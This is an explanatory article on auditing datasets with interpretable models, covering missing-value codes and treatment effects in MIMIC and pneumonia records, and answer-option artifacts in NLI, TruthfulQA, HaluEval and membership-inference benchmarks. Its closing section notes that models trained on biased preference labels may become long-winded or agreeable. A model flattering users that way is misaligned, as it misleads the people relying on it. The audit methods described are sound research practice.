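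Other codes are harder to recognise because they look like real values. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, describes a researcher who plotted the ages in a set of patient records and found a suspicious number of 99-year-olds. The doctors who owned the data explained that they entered 99 when they did not know a patient's age. In an additive model, such a code could produce a sudden change at the end of the age curve, which a reader might mistake for a real effect of very old age.

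Filling in missing values with the average moves the problem to the middle of the curve, as with the PF ratio dip in MIMIC-II. Chen and colleagues report that 60% of patients had no measurement and were assigned the average of the others, 323.6 (Chang and colleagues give 332). Clinicians often skip the measurement if colour returns quickly after they pinch a patient's fingertip, which suggests that blood oxygen is good. Redrawing the curve can't fix the dip, because these healthy patients now share a value with people whose lungs are impaired.

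The 60% figure amounts to about 14,700 people, while the bin that Zhong and colleagues examined held about three. This difference supports the missing-data explanation of the dip.

Chen and colleagues automated the search for such spikes. Filling gaps with the mean leaves the mean unchanged, so the program knows which bin of the curve to examine. It measures how sharply the curve bends there. For bins of equal width, the measure is proportional to

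f(next bin) − 2 × f(this bin) + f(previous bin)

The result is near zero on a straight stretch and large at a spike or dip. An outlier detector compares it with the results for all other bins in the model and flags about the most extreme 5%. The program flagged four of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, where the spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed by eye. None of the flagged inputs had been complete in the original data. Because the detector always flags about 5% of bins, researchers need to count the records at a flagged value to decide whether the flag reflects a flaw in the data.

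More sophisticated imputation methods can do more damage. MissForest predicts each missing value from the patient's other values with a random forest, and nearest-neighbour imputation fills in the average of similar patients. Most of the missing PF ratios were probably near 1,000, the healthy end. Both methods filled in lower values, spread between 0 and 800, which lowered the predicted risk of truly sick patients across that range, so the error did not show up as a single dip. For urea, the same methods produced many small spikes.

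Chen and colleagues exposed the problem by adding a large constant to every filled-in value before fitting, so that filled-in and measured values could not overlap. The EBM then learned a separate curve for each group, and they subtracted the constant to draw both curves on the same axis. For the PF ratio, the curve for filled-in values ran far below the one for measured values. The two should have been close if the imputation had been sound.

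A readable model can also help explain why values are missing. Chen and colleagues trained EBMs on MIMIC-II to predict whether each measurement was absent. The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of nine inputs, and about 0.98 for sodium and 0.99 for urea. Sodium was more likely to be missing when bilirubin was missing, but the curve for measured bilirubin was flat, so its level made no difference. Both findings are explained by the fact that laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a larger panel that always includes sodium. Urea was missing more often when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for people without a fever.

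Chen and colleagues also propose a test of whether values are missing purely at random. The analyst gives missing values their own code, fits an EBM, and divides the score at that code by its standard error. If values are missing at random, the score should be close to zero, the average for everyone. They tried the test on simulated gaps in MIMIC-II and compared it with Little's test, the standard statistical method. When the gaps depended on other inputs, the EBM test detected this in 89% to 91% of datasets, and Little's test in all of them. When the gaps were random, the EBM test raised a false alarm in 0.5% to 8% of datasets, against 3.5% to 7% for Little's test. Little's test is therefore the better detector, but the EBM also shows whether people with missing values have higher or lower risk than average.

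Two kinds of missing value in the same column can be associated with risk in opposite directions. In American records of births and infant deaths from 2013, some fathers had declined to give their education, and their children had a slightly raised risk of death. Another 10% of records came from areas still using a birth certificate that did not ask for it. Children in that group had a slightly lower risk than average, so those areas probably differed from the rest of the country in other ways. A single code for "missing" would have combined the two groups.

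People can miss a flaw even when they have the right graph. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Kaur and colleagues, who planted an error in census data by changing the age of 10% of people earning more than $50,000 to the mean, 38. They gave participants either a GAM or SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. Only 4 of 11 participants mentioned the missing-value error, and 3 mentioned redundant inputs that the researchers had also planted. A simple program given the same explanations could detect the altered ages if it received more than about 10 data points at a time. Most participants therefore overlooked evidence that was present in the explanations, which is a good reason to run an automatic search before the expert reads them.

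### Jumps and reversals caused by treatment

Doctors' decisions often change abruptly when a measurement passes a round number, but there is no biological reason for the body to do the same. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects." Lengerich and colleagues simulated how such effects arise and then built tests to find them.

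Their simulation starts with two curves, one for the risk of untreated patients and one for the risk of treated patients. The observed risk at any value of a measurement x is the average of the two, weighted by the share of patients who receive treatment:

observed risk(x) = (1 − share treated(x)) × untreated risk(x) + share treated(x) × treated risk(x)

Suppose the untreated risk of death rises steadily with x, treatment holds the risk at 20%, and doctors treat everyone whose untreated risk would be above 30%. The observed risk climbs to 30% and then drops at once to 20%. Patients just below the threshold, who would have done better with treatment, die more often than sicker patients just above it. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is gradual and the curve has a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this setup, combining four kinds of treatment benefit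 with strict or loose use of a threshold, and every oddity in the observed curves was either a jump or a reversal of direction.

When doctors start treatment at the best possible point, in this example at an untreated risk of 20%, the observed curve rises to 20% and then stays flat, with no jump or hump. A model fitted to these records would still underestimate the risk of leaving the sickest patients untreated. An auditor who searches only for odd shapes will therefore miss the problem in these records.

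The test for a jump compares two versions of a fitted curve. One is the original, f. The other, f̃, replaces the step at a threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring points. The test statistic is

T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | f̃)

A large positive T means that the recorded deaths fit the step much better than the slope. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives a confidence interval for T. It is better to calculate T on patients left out of the fitting, because T tends to be too high when calculated on the same deaths used to fit the curve.

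To find reversals, the program computes the sign of the slope at each point on the curve, plus for rising and minus for falling. It then applies changepoint detection, a statistical method for finding where a sequence's pattern changes. A run of pluses followed by a run of minuses marks a peak. Lengerich and colleagues ignore valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with higher risk on either side. The pneumonia curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has an unsurprising valley at 1 mg/dL and a suspicious peak at 3.5 mg/dL. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists both search tools in the ebm_utils package.

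Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, which cover intensive care at one hospital system over three decades. MIMIC-II has 24,509 hospital stays, MIMIC-III has 27,349 and MIMIC-IV has 76,540. MIMIC-IV also records treatments, so the team could check whether treatment changed at the same values where risk changed.

Sodium gave the most stable reversal. Risk was low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rose on either side, as doctors would expect. But in all three datasets, risk began to fall above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, the use of water and electrolyte replacement increased at about the sodium level where risk began to fall. This supports the idea that doctors treated severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

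The reversal for creatinine grew stronger over time. In MIMIC-IV, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels, dropping below the risk at healthy levels. The use of continuous dialysis increased sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The increase at 6 fits the falling risk well, but the increase at 3 occurs where risk is near its highest. Patients on long-term dialysis may also contribute to the drop in risk, since they can have very high creatinine without being newly ill. Comparing them with patients whose kidneys had just failed would help separate the two explanations.

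Urea changed in the opposite direction. In MIMIC-II, risk rose steeply between 20 and 35 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 100. The rise was much smaller in the later datasets, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to better treatment and to risk scores that combine urea with other measurements. This is good for patients but makes auditing harder. The flatter curve may reflect more effective treatment of patients with high urea, so a model that learned it could still be unsafe for deciding who needs that treatment.

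The match between treatment and risk is stronger evidence than the pneumonia team had for its explanation of the asthma pattern. It is still a correlation, and Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies will be needed to establish the cause. They also acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data.

They make a stronger claim about sodium, writing that "any accurate model trained on these datasets has learned" the reversal. They also trained neural networks and XGBoost models, but the comparison they describe is of accuracy, and the evidence for the reversal comes from the GAM's curves. A model can be accurate overall and still miss a local pattern, as Chang and colleagues' splines missed the PF ratio dip. The claim is a reasonable prediction about opaque models trained on MIMIC, and checking it would require varying the sodium level in those models' inputs.

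### Duplicates, wrong labels and leakage

Duplicate records are hard to see in a fitted curve. If the same patient appears 20 times, the copies can create a bump at that patient's values, and most resamples will include some of the copies, so the error bars around the bump will be too narrow. Accuracy figures may be a better clue. DataRobot's *Running Code and Failed Models* describes a test on SARCOS, a widely used robotics benchmark, in which the model's score differed greatly between the validation data and the official test set. A search showed that every row of the test set was also in the training set. Searching for identical rows is quick enough to do before fitting any model. The search should ignore identification numbers, which can differ between copies.

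Random labelling errors flatten the curves. If a share e of the labels is wrong, in both directions equally, a true risk p appears in the data as

p + e × (1 − 2p)

If 5% of labels are wrong, a group with a true risk of 1% seems to have a risk of about 6%, and no group can seem to have a risk above 95%. A curve that levels off where experts expect it to keep rising is therefore a reason to relabel a sample from that region. Systematic errors can appear as a step in the curve for the date, the site or the annotator.

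A label can also be recorded correctly and still mean something unexpected. In the hospital readmission data, Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd pattern at the start of the age curve. Risk was below average for the first two months of life, then slightly above average from 3 to 15 months. The hospital recorded birth as an admission, so a baby who went home healthy and came back within 30 days counted as a readmission. They had to enlarge that part of the graph to see the pattern, because the age axis ran to about 100 years.

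Leakage means that an input contains information from after the moment of prediction. Suppose a lender wants to predict which new loans will default and trains on a table that includes the total repaid on each loan. Borrowers who defaulted have usually repaid less, so the curve for that field will span a much wider range than the others and accuracy will look very high. But new applicants have repaid nothing, so the field can't help predict which of them will default. Fiddler's *Debugging Predictions Using Explainable AI* recommends looking at which inputs matter most to a model to find such fields. The date each value was recorded then shows whether the field is a leak, and refitting without it shows how much of the accuracy depended on it.

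The pneumonia records have a subtler flaw in their timing. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the values came from patients' first 48 hours in hospital. Some did not exist when a doctor had to decide whether to admit the patient, and some may already reflect treatment. Neither problem necessarily produces a strange curve, so the auditor has to ask when values were recorded even if every graph looks sensible.

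### Telling a real bump from noise

The age curve in the pneumonia model has two unexpected features. Risk jumps at 86, and it appears to fall above 100. Caruana described the fall in the 2017 slides as "Age 105 is safer than Age 95."

The drop above 100 is the weaker of the two. Very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars from 90 to 106 are wide enough for the true risk to be constant. Caruana and colleagues thought mild overfitting was the most likely cause, though they also mention that people who live past 100 may be unusually robust. Chance could easily produce such a drop. If 20 patients were over 100 and each had a 20% risk of dying, the expected number of deaths would be four, but two or fewer would die about one time in five. An auditor should look up these patients individually and check that their recorded ages are not codes or typing errors.

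The jump at 86 needs more investigation, because many more patients lie on either side of it. Caruana and colleagues suggested that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, but they also noted that the error bars widen from that age and that the model might have created the jump. An earlier jump, at 67, had tighter error bars, and they linked it to retirement and changes in health insurance. An auditor could investigate the insurance explanation by adding insurance status to the inputs and seeing whether the jump shrinks.

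Caruana and colleagues proposed refitting the model on other samples to see whether the rise at 86 persists. For each refit, it is useful to calculate the size of the jump, which is the curve's height just after it minus the height just before. The error bars at each age do not directly show how much this difference varies, because the right-hand part of the curve, including the ages just before the jump, may shift up or down between refits while the jump stays the same size. If the difference is positive in nearly every refit, the jump is unlikely to depend on a handful of patients.

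Refitting the same algorithm will also reproduce its artifacts, including the false steps of tree-based models, so the jump needs checking in a second kind of additive model. A smooth model is a poor check because smoothing can remove the drop above 100 whether or not it is real. The splines that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data missed much of the detail in the age curve. A model that can fit steps but penalizes each one, such as FLAM, makes a fairer comparison.

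A second dataset can show whether the cause exists elsewhere. In MIMIC, Lengerich and colleagues found jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 that faded over the years and one at 80 that persisted in all three versions, but they reported none at 86. This is only weak evidence against a general change in care at 85, because MIMIC covers intensive-care patients with many illnesses and comes from a different hospital and period. Pneumonia records from other hospitals in the late 1980s would be a closer test.

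## Auditing text datasets with surface cues and partial inputs

Doctors know roughly how a curve for sodium or age should look, but nobody has similar expectations about how often a true sentence should contain the word "no". Artifacts in text mostly arise because the people or language models that wrote the examples used different words for different labels, or wrote more for one label than for another.

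Auditors look for these habits in two ways. They can count simple features of each text, such as its length and number of negations, and fit a small transparent model to the counts. They can also hide part of the input that should be necessary, such as the question in a question-answering dataset, and train a classifier on the rest. If this classifier, called a partial-input baseline, beats guessing, the remaining text contains information about the label. Counting shows which cue is responsible, but only if the auditor thought to count it. A partial-input baseline can pick up cues nobody thought of, though if it is a neural network, the auditor still has to work out what they are. Auditors can combine the two methods by fitting a transparent model to features of a partial input.

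### Guessing the label from half of the example

Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs released in 2015, crowd workers read photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind per caption. Without the caption, "The man is asleep" could have any of the three labels, so a classifier that receives only the hypotheses should be right about a third of the time.

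In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier with fastText, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Logistic regression on short sequences of words and letters gave similar results.

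They then looked for words that appeared unusually often under one label. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" to entailment, and "tall" and "sad" to neutral. Even "cat" pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. "Sleeping", one of the strongest cues, appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many cues, each of which covered few examples.

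Some of the workers' habits may have come from their instructions, which used a caption about two dogs running through a field as an example. The sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and the sample neutral sentence added that the dogs were running to catch a stick. Workers apparently copied both techniques, replacing specific nouns with general ones and adding purposes that their captions didn't mention. When an audit finds a cue like this, the instructions are a good place to look for its origin.

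In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, close to fastText's score. Two of the other datasets show why an auditor needs to know which cues the classifier uses. In one, a program had created hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad grammar seems to have revealed the label. Of 50 hypotheses the network correctly labelled as not entailed, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 it correctly labelled as entailed. The other dataset contained hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The network's high score there reflects general knowledge that a good model should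 have, so it is weaker evidence of an artifact.

The problem also occurs in specialist data. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 62.6 on a clinical dataset, compared with 33.3 for guessing.

### What the full models did with the cues

These baselines are data surrogates, so they don't show whether a network that receives both sentences relies on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out by splitting SNLI's test set into an Easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a Hard part, which it had not. The best of three neural networks scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. But a network that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on Hard. The best network usually chose the right label there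 despite a misleading hypothesis, and some of the gap between its two scores may exist because Hard examples are harder in other ways.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained RoBERTa, a neural language model, on SNLI, where it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They chose test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a caption about a green field but follows from an edited caption about the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

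RoBERTa gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when neutral examples were edited into entailments. A word-based model that received both sentences scored 16% overall, although the choice of examples put it at a disadvantage. SNLI did contain artifacts, but RoBERTa mostly overrode them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets and found mixed results, with some models trained on full inputs still relying on partial-input cues.

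### A test for single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced informal lists of giveaway words with a statistical test. For each word and label, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. p₀ is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three. The result is the gap between p̂ and p₀ in standard errors.

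TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, provides a worked example. One version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, counted the word "no" in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. So n is 244, p̂ is 0.799, and

z = (0.799 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 244) = 9.3

The same calculation for other words in their list gives:

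| Word | True answers | False answers | Share true | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 | 80% | 9.3 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 | 100% | 7.8 |
| not | 96 | 38 | 72% | 5.0 |
| doesn't | 5 | 1 | 83% | 1.6 |
| never | 7 | 6 | 54% | 0.3 |

Anyone who tests many words will find a few that look uneven by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% significance level by the number of words tested. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, z has to reach about 5. For the 14 negation words on the TruthfulQA list, the threshold is about 3.2, and "no", "nothing" and "not" all reach it. "Doesn't" leans towards true answers slightly more than "no" does, but it appears in only six answers, too few to rule out chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, applies the test only to words that occur at least 20 times and flags 83 of 3,852 words.

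Because z grows with the square root of n, the test detects common words that only slightly favor one label, which a ranking by p̂ alone would miss. In SNLI, the strongest evidence for the neutral label came from "for" and "to". For the same reason, collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance and makes it easier for a model to learn. Suppose people collecting film reviews discard a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". If the word was evenly split to begin with, the positive share of the remaining reviews that contain it is 1 / (2 − r), or 56% when r is 0.2. With 100 such reviews, z would be only 1.1, but with 10,000 it would be 11.

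Whether a word with a large z is an artifact depends on the intended use, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should reveal the label in a test of language understanding, since "amazing" can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. But they accept that someone who only wants to sort film reviews could sensibly use the word.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a trained model learns these associations. They gave ALBERT, a neural language model trained on SNLI, a single word as one sentence and left the other blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference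 for entailment in a RoBERTa model was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence, and Srikanth and Rudinger's result suggests that it often does.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote several true and false reference answers to each of 817 questions, mainly for grading free-form replies. Many of these answers paraphrased each other, which was useful for grading but caused problems when people began using them as multiple-choice options.

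In January 2025, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja showed how much TruthfulQA's answer options reveal about the correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) presents a decision tree that never receives the question and relies on two test-taking tricks. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another, since it can't be the only correct answer. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies that water can become wine, so a test-taker can cross out the first statement when both are listed. The second is to choose the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" in a list of accidents. The tree applies both tricks, keeps the result with fewer options, and picks one of those at random.

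Turner labelled 256 questions by hand and calculated that the tree would get 79.6% of them right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. He later found a mistake in how he had applied the first trick, so 79.6% is probably slightly too high. When he had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, decide which options remained after each trick, the tree scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, had scored 60% at its release.

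Only the tree in this audit is transparent. Its two inputs come from a language model (or, in the theoretical version, from a person's judgement), and nobody can read how Gemini decides which option is odd. Many options also repeat the question in full, so hiding the question doesn't always keep it from Gemini. Gemini could also have used its knowledge of the subject to choose the odd one out. The result shows that the options are exploitable, but it doesn't provide a readable rule for exploiting them.

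Turner and Kurzeja found a much simpler rule for HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot made-up answers. Calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93.3% of the time on its question-answering part, where GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. Length rules also reached 82.6% on dialogues and 67.4% on summaries. They picked the best cut-off on the same data they tested it on, but fitting a single number to thousands of examples leaves little room for overfitting. According to Namjoo and colleagues, the rule works because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. HaluBench, a later benchmark, includes 10,000 of these examples and has the same flaw.

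### The reply and the two-option version

Lin and Evans, now with James Chua, responded the same month with a new version of TruthfulQA that has one true and one false answer per question, so neither is the odd one out. They chose false answers that expressed the relevant misconception and, where possible, matched the true answer in format and length.

They also tested language models on both versions and found that the scores were closely correlated. They concluded that models prompted without worked examples had probably not been using the tricks much, so most earlier results were still valid. They note that nearly all models did better on the two-option version, which would be surprising if the extra options had been helping. This argument is weak because guessing is right half the time with two options and less than a quarter of the time with the original set, so most models would score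 higher anyway. The correlation is better evidence, though it would also appear if more capable models were better at both the subject and the tricks.

The new version also had leaks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on half of the answer pairs without their questions. It then picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model can often tell that a statement about watermelon seeds is false without reading the question. An opaque baseline like this can't show how much of the accuracy comes from knowledge and how much from the answers' style.

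### Six surface cues

Namjoo and colleagues separated out the style. They reduced each answer in the two-option version to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how much its vocabulary varies

None of these concerns the subject. In cross-validation, a logistic regression fitted to the 1,580 answers labelled 68.9% of them correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. The two answers to each question were kept in the same fold so that neither could help predict the other.

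Negation accounted for most of this. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, and without the two negation features the AUC fell to 0.592. Length added very little because Lin, Chua and Evans had balanced it, with true and false answers averaging 9.4 and 8.6 words. The imbalance in negation is understandable, since the true reply to a question about a myth is often a denial. Negation would be a reasonable cue if the task were only to answer questions about myths, but it is an artifact in a general test of truthfulness.

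The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question answering and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark with hallucinations written by a language model. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the AUC was 0.509, barely above chance. It was only 0.591 on SNLI, although earlier classifiers had shown that SNLI's hypotheses alone reveal much about the labels. The six features include "nobody" and "no" but not other revealing words such as "sleeping" and "cat". A low score therefore rules out only the cues that the auditor counted. Even a partial-input baseline that uses every word can miss an artifact that appears only when the parts are combined, as Shi Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2019.

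### Pruning the pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the question pairs that contributed most to the leak. Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair the score

Σ |β| × |Δz|

where β is the logistic regression's weight for a cue and Δz is the difference between the pair's two answers on that cue, in standard deviations. The sum includes only cues on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. A pair with an extra "no" in its true answer scores points for negation, while a pair with the extra "no" in its false answer scores none, because it helps to balance the data. The procedure is:

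1. Fit the logistic regression to the remaining pairs and measure its AUC by cross-validation.
2. If the AUC is above 0.53, remove the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.
3. Once the AUC is at or below 0.53, go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push it above 0.53 again.

This left 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the last step had restored. The AUC fell to 0.528 and the accuracy to 52.2%. Refitting after each removal was essential, because when they scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never dropped below 0.583. They also tried AFLite, an older method that removes the examples most predictable from a neural network's representation of the text. When AFLite had cut the dataset to the same size, the AUC was 0.603.

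The near-chance result partly follows from the method, since Audit-Prune measures its success with the same six cues it uses for pruning. Other cues may remain, as they did in GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the HellaSwag benchmark. The filtering reduced the accuracy that models could reach when prompted without the question, but a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the answer options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original.

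Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but all 11 in a category of errors about location.

### Classifiers trained on the data

To see whether opaque models learn the cues, Namjoo and colleagues built nine classifiers that label an answer as true or false. Each passes the text through a neural language model and fits a logistic regression to the model's internal representation. They trained each classifier on all 790 pairs, on random sets of 476, and on the pruned set of 476.

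The researchers tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. In each pair, the false answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and is longer, while the true answer is a short, plain assertion. A language model wrote the pairs, a second one checked them, and the researchers verified each pair against written sources. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, so guessing scores 50. The p-value compares the full set with the pruned one.

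| Language model used | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Pruned 476 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | <0.001 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 0.008 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | <0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 0.29 |
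| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 0.011 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 0.21 |

Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% after training on the full data. With 131 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, so only the Llama and BGE-large classifiers were clearly worse than guessing. A score that far below chance is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%. Five classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount when trained on the pruned pairs, though Llama and BGE-large stayed below 50%. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain the gains, since all nine did better with the pruned pairs than with random sets of the same size.

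The reversed answers are oddly worded. One sample in the instructions to the language model asserts the myth about ostriches by saying they never resist burying their heads. Such wording may itself be confusing, which would lower the scores even without a shortcut. But confusing wording wouldn't explain why the same sentences became easier after pruning. The change in topics might explain part of that improvement, and the random sets don't control for topic.

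On another 131 pairs, written without regard to the cues, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine opaque classifiers, so ordinary test questions would not have revealed the problem. The logistic regression on the six cues got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on the pruned data, because pruning had weakened the cues without reversing them and the model had no other information. The nine opaque classifiers did have other information, which is probably why weakening the cues was enough to improve most of them.

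### Tested on the data or trained on it

Lin, Chua and Evans found little sign that language models used the tricks in the original version of TruthfulQA, while several classifiers trained on the two-option version had plainly learned to treat negation as a sign of truth. The findings involve different cues, and they also differ in whether the models were trained on the dataset. A language model that is only tested on TruthfulQA relies on patterns from its earlier training, where a sentence with "no" in it is not especially likely to be true. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA improves its score with every such pattern it learns from the answers.

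Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, showing it only the answer options. The model chose correctly 23% of the time when prompted, and 41% after training on such options. They note that a model that can exploit the options might not do so when it also has the question.

Namjoo and colleagues also ranked 14 language models on the full TruthfulQA and on the pruned pairs, and the two rankings correlated at 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.961 and was below 0.915 in 8% of cases, so removing the cue changed the ranking only slightly more than removing pairs at random. The ranking would also change little if every model gained equally from the cue, so this result doesn't prove that none of them used it.

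An artifact can thus mislead models trained on a dataset while barely affecting models that are only tested on it. An auditor should ask whether the data is for training or testing, though the distinction is not always obvious. Turner and Kurzeja examined a set of true and hallucinated answers that researchers had collected to build a steering vector, a direction they add to a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The shorter answer was the true one 65% of the time. Nobody trains the model's weights on that data, but the vector is computed from the difference between the two kinds of answer, so it may partly encode length. Worked examples in a prompt could also pass an artifact on to a model without changing its weights. With 256 of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the original TruthfulQA, when the best published score was 80.8%, though the examples may also have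 taught it what kind of answer was expected.

### Membership-inference benchmarks

A membership-inference attack is a method for inferring whether a text was in a model's training data. People use such attacks to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and comparable texts that it did not train on (non-members). Few developers publish such a split, so researchers have often assembled their own. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

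Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested simple methods on eight of these benchmarks without using the language model. This is a partial-input baseline that leaves out the model under attack. On WikiMIA, they extracted every date in a text and called the text a member if the latest one fell before 2023. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, this rule found 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Their methods beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks.

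Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently obtained an AUC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA with shallow decision trees trained on word counts. The most useful words were years, including 2014, 2022 and 2023. Removing the obvious cue often left another. In one collection of Project Gutenberg books, members and non-members had similar original publication dates, but the website had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files, and the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.889. The remaining clues included old spellings such as "mediæval".

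Many of these attacks are exceptions to the rule about testing and training. They measure only how predictable a text is to the language model and learn nothing from the benchmark, yet the date difference appears to have inflated their scores. This is probably because text about later events is less predictable to a model whether or not it has memorised the earlier text. When Meeus and colleagues ran nine attacks on members and non-members from a random split of one model's data, none did significantly better than guessing. The date difference had made attacks that barely worked look effective.

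A random split is the obvious remedy, and the word classifier of Meeus and colleagues had an AUC close to 0.5 on data sampled directly from one. But random splits of web text contain near-copies on both sides, so the MIMIR benchmark excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. With the strictest filter, the word classifier's AUC rose to 0.73 for scientific papers and 0.86 for computer code, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts. *Leak It* (2026) also reports a leftover signal in MIMIR, where dates gave an AUC of only 0.556 but word counts gave 0.646. Removing one difference from a dataset can introduce another, so the auditor has to rerun the word classifier after every filter.

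## Auditing preference data before training a language model

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that somebody preferred, whereas in the datasets covered so far each example has its own label. Developers use these comparisons late in training to make a language model that can already follow instructions give answers people like. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice. If people tended to pick longer responses, or responses that agreed with them, a model trained on their choices may learn to be long-winded or agreeable.

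### From comparisons to behaviour

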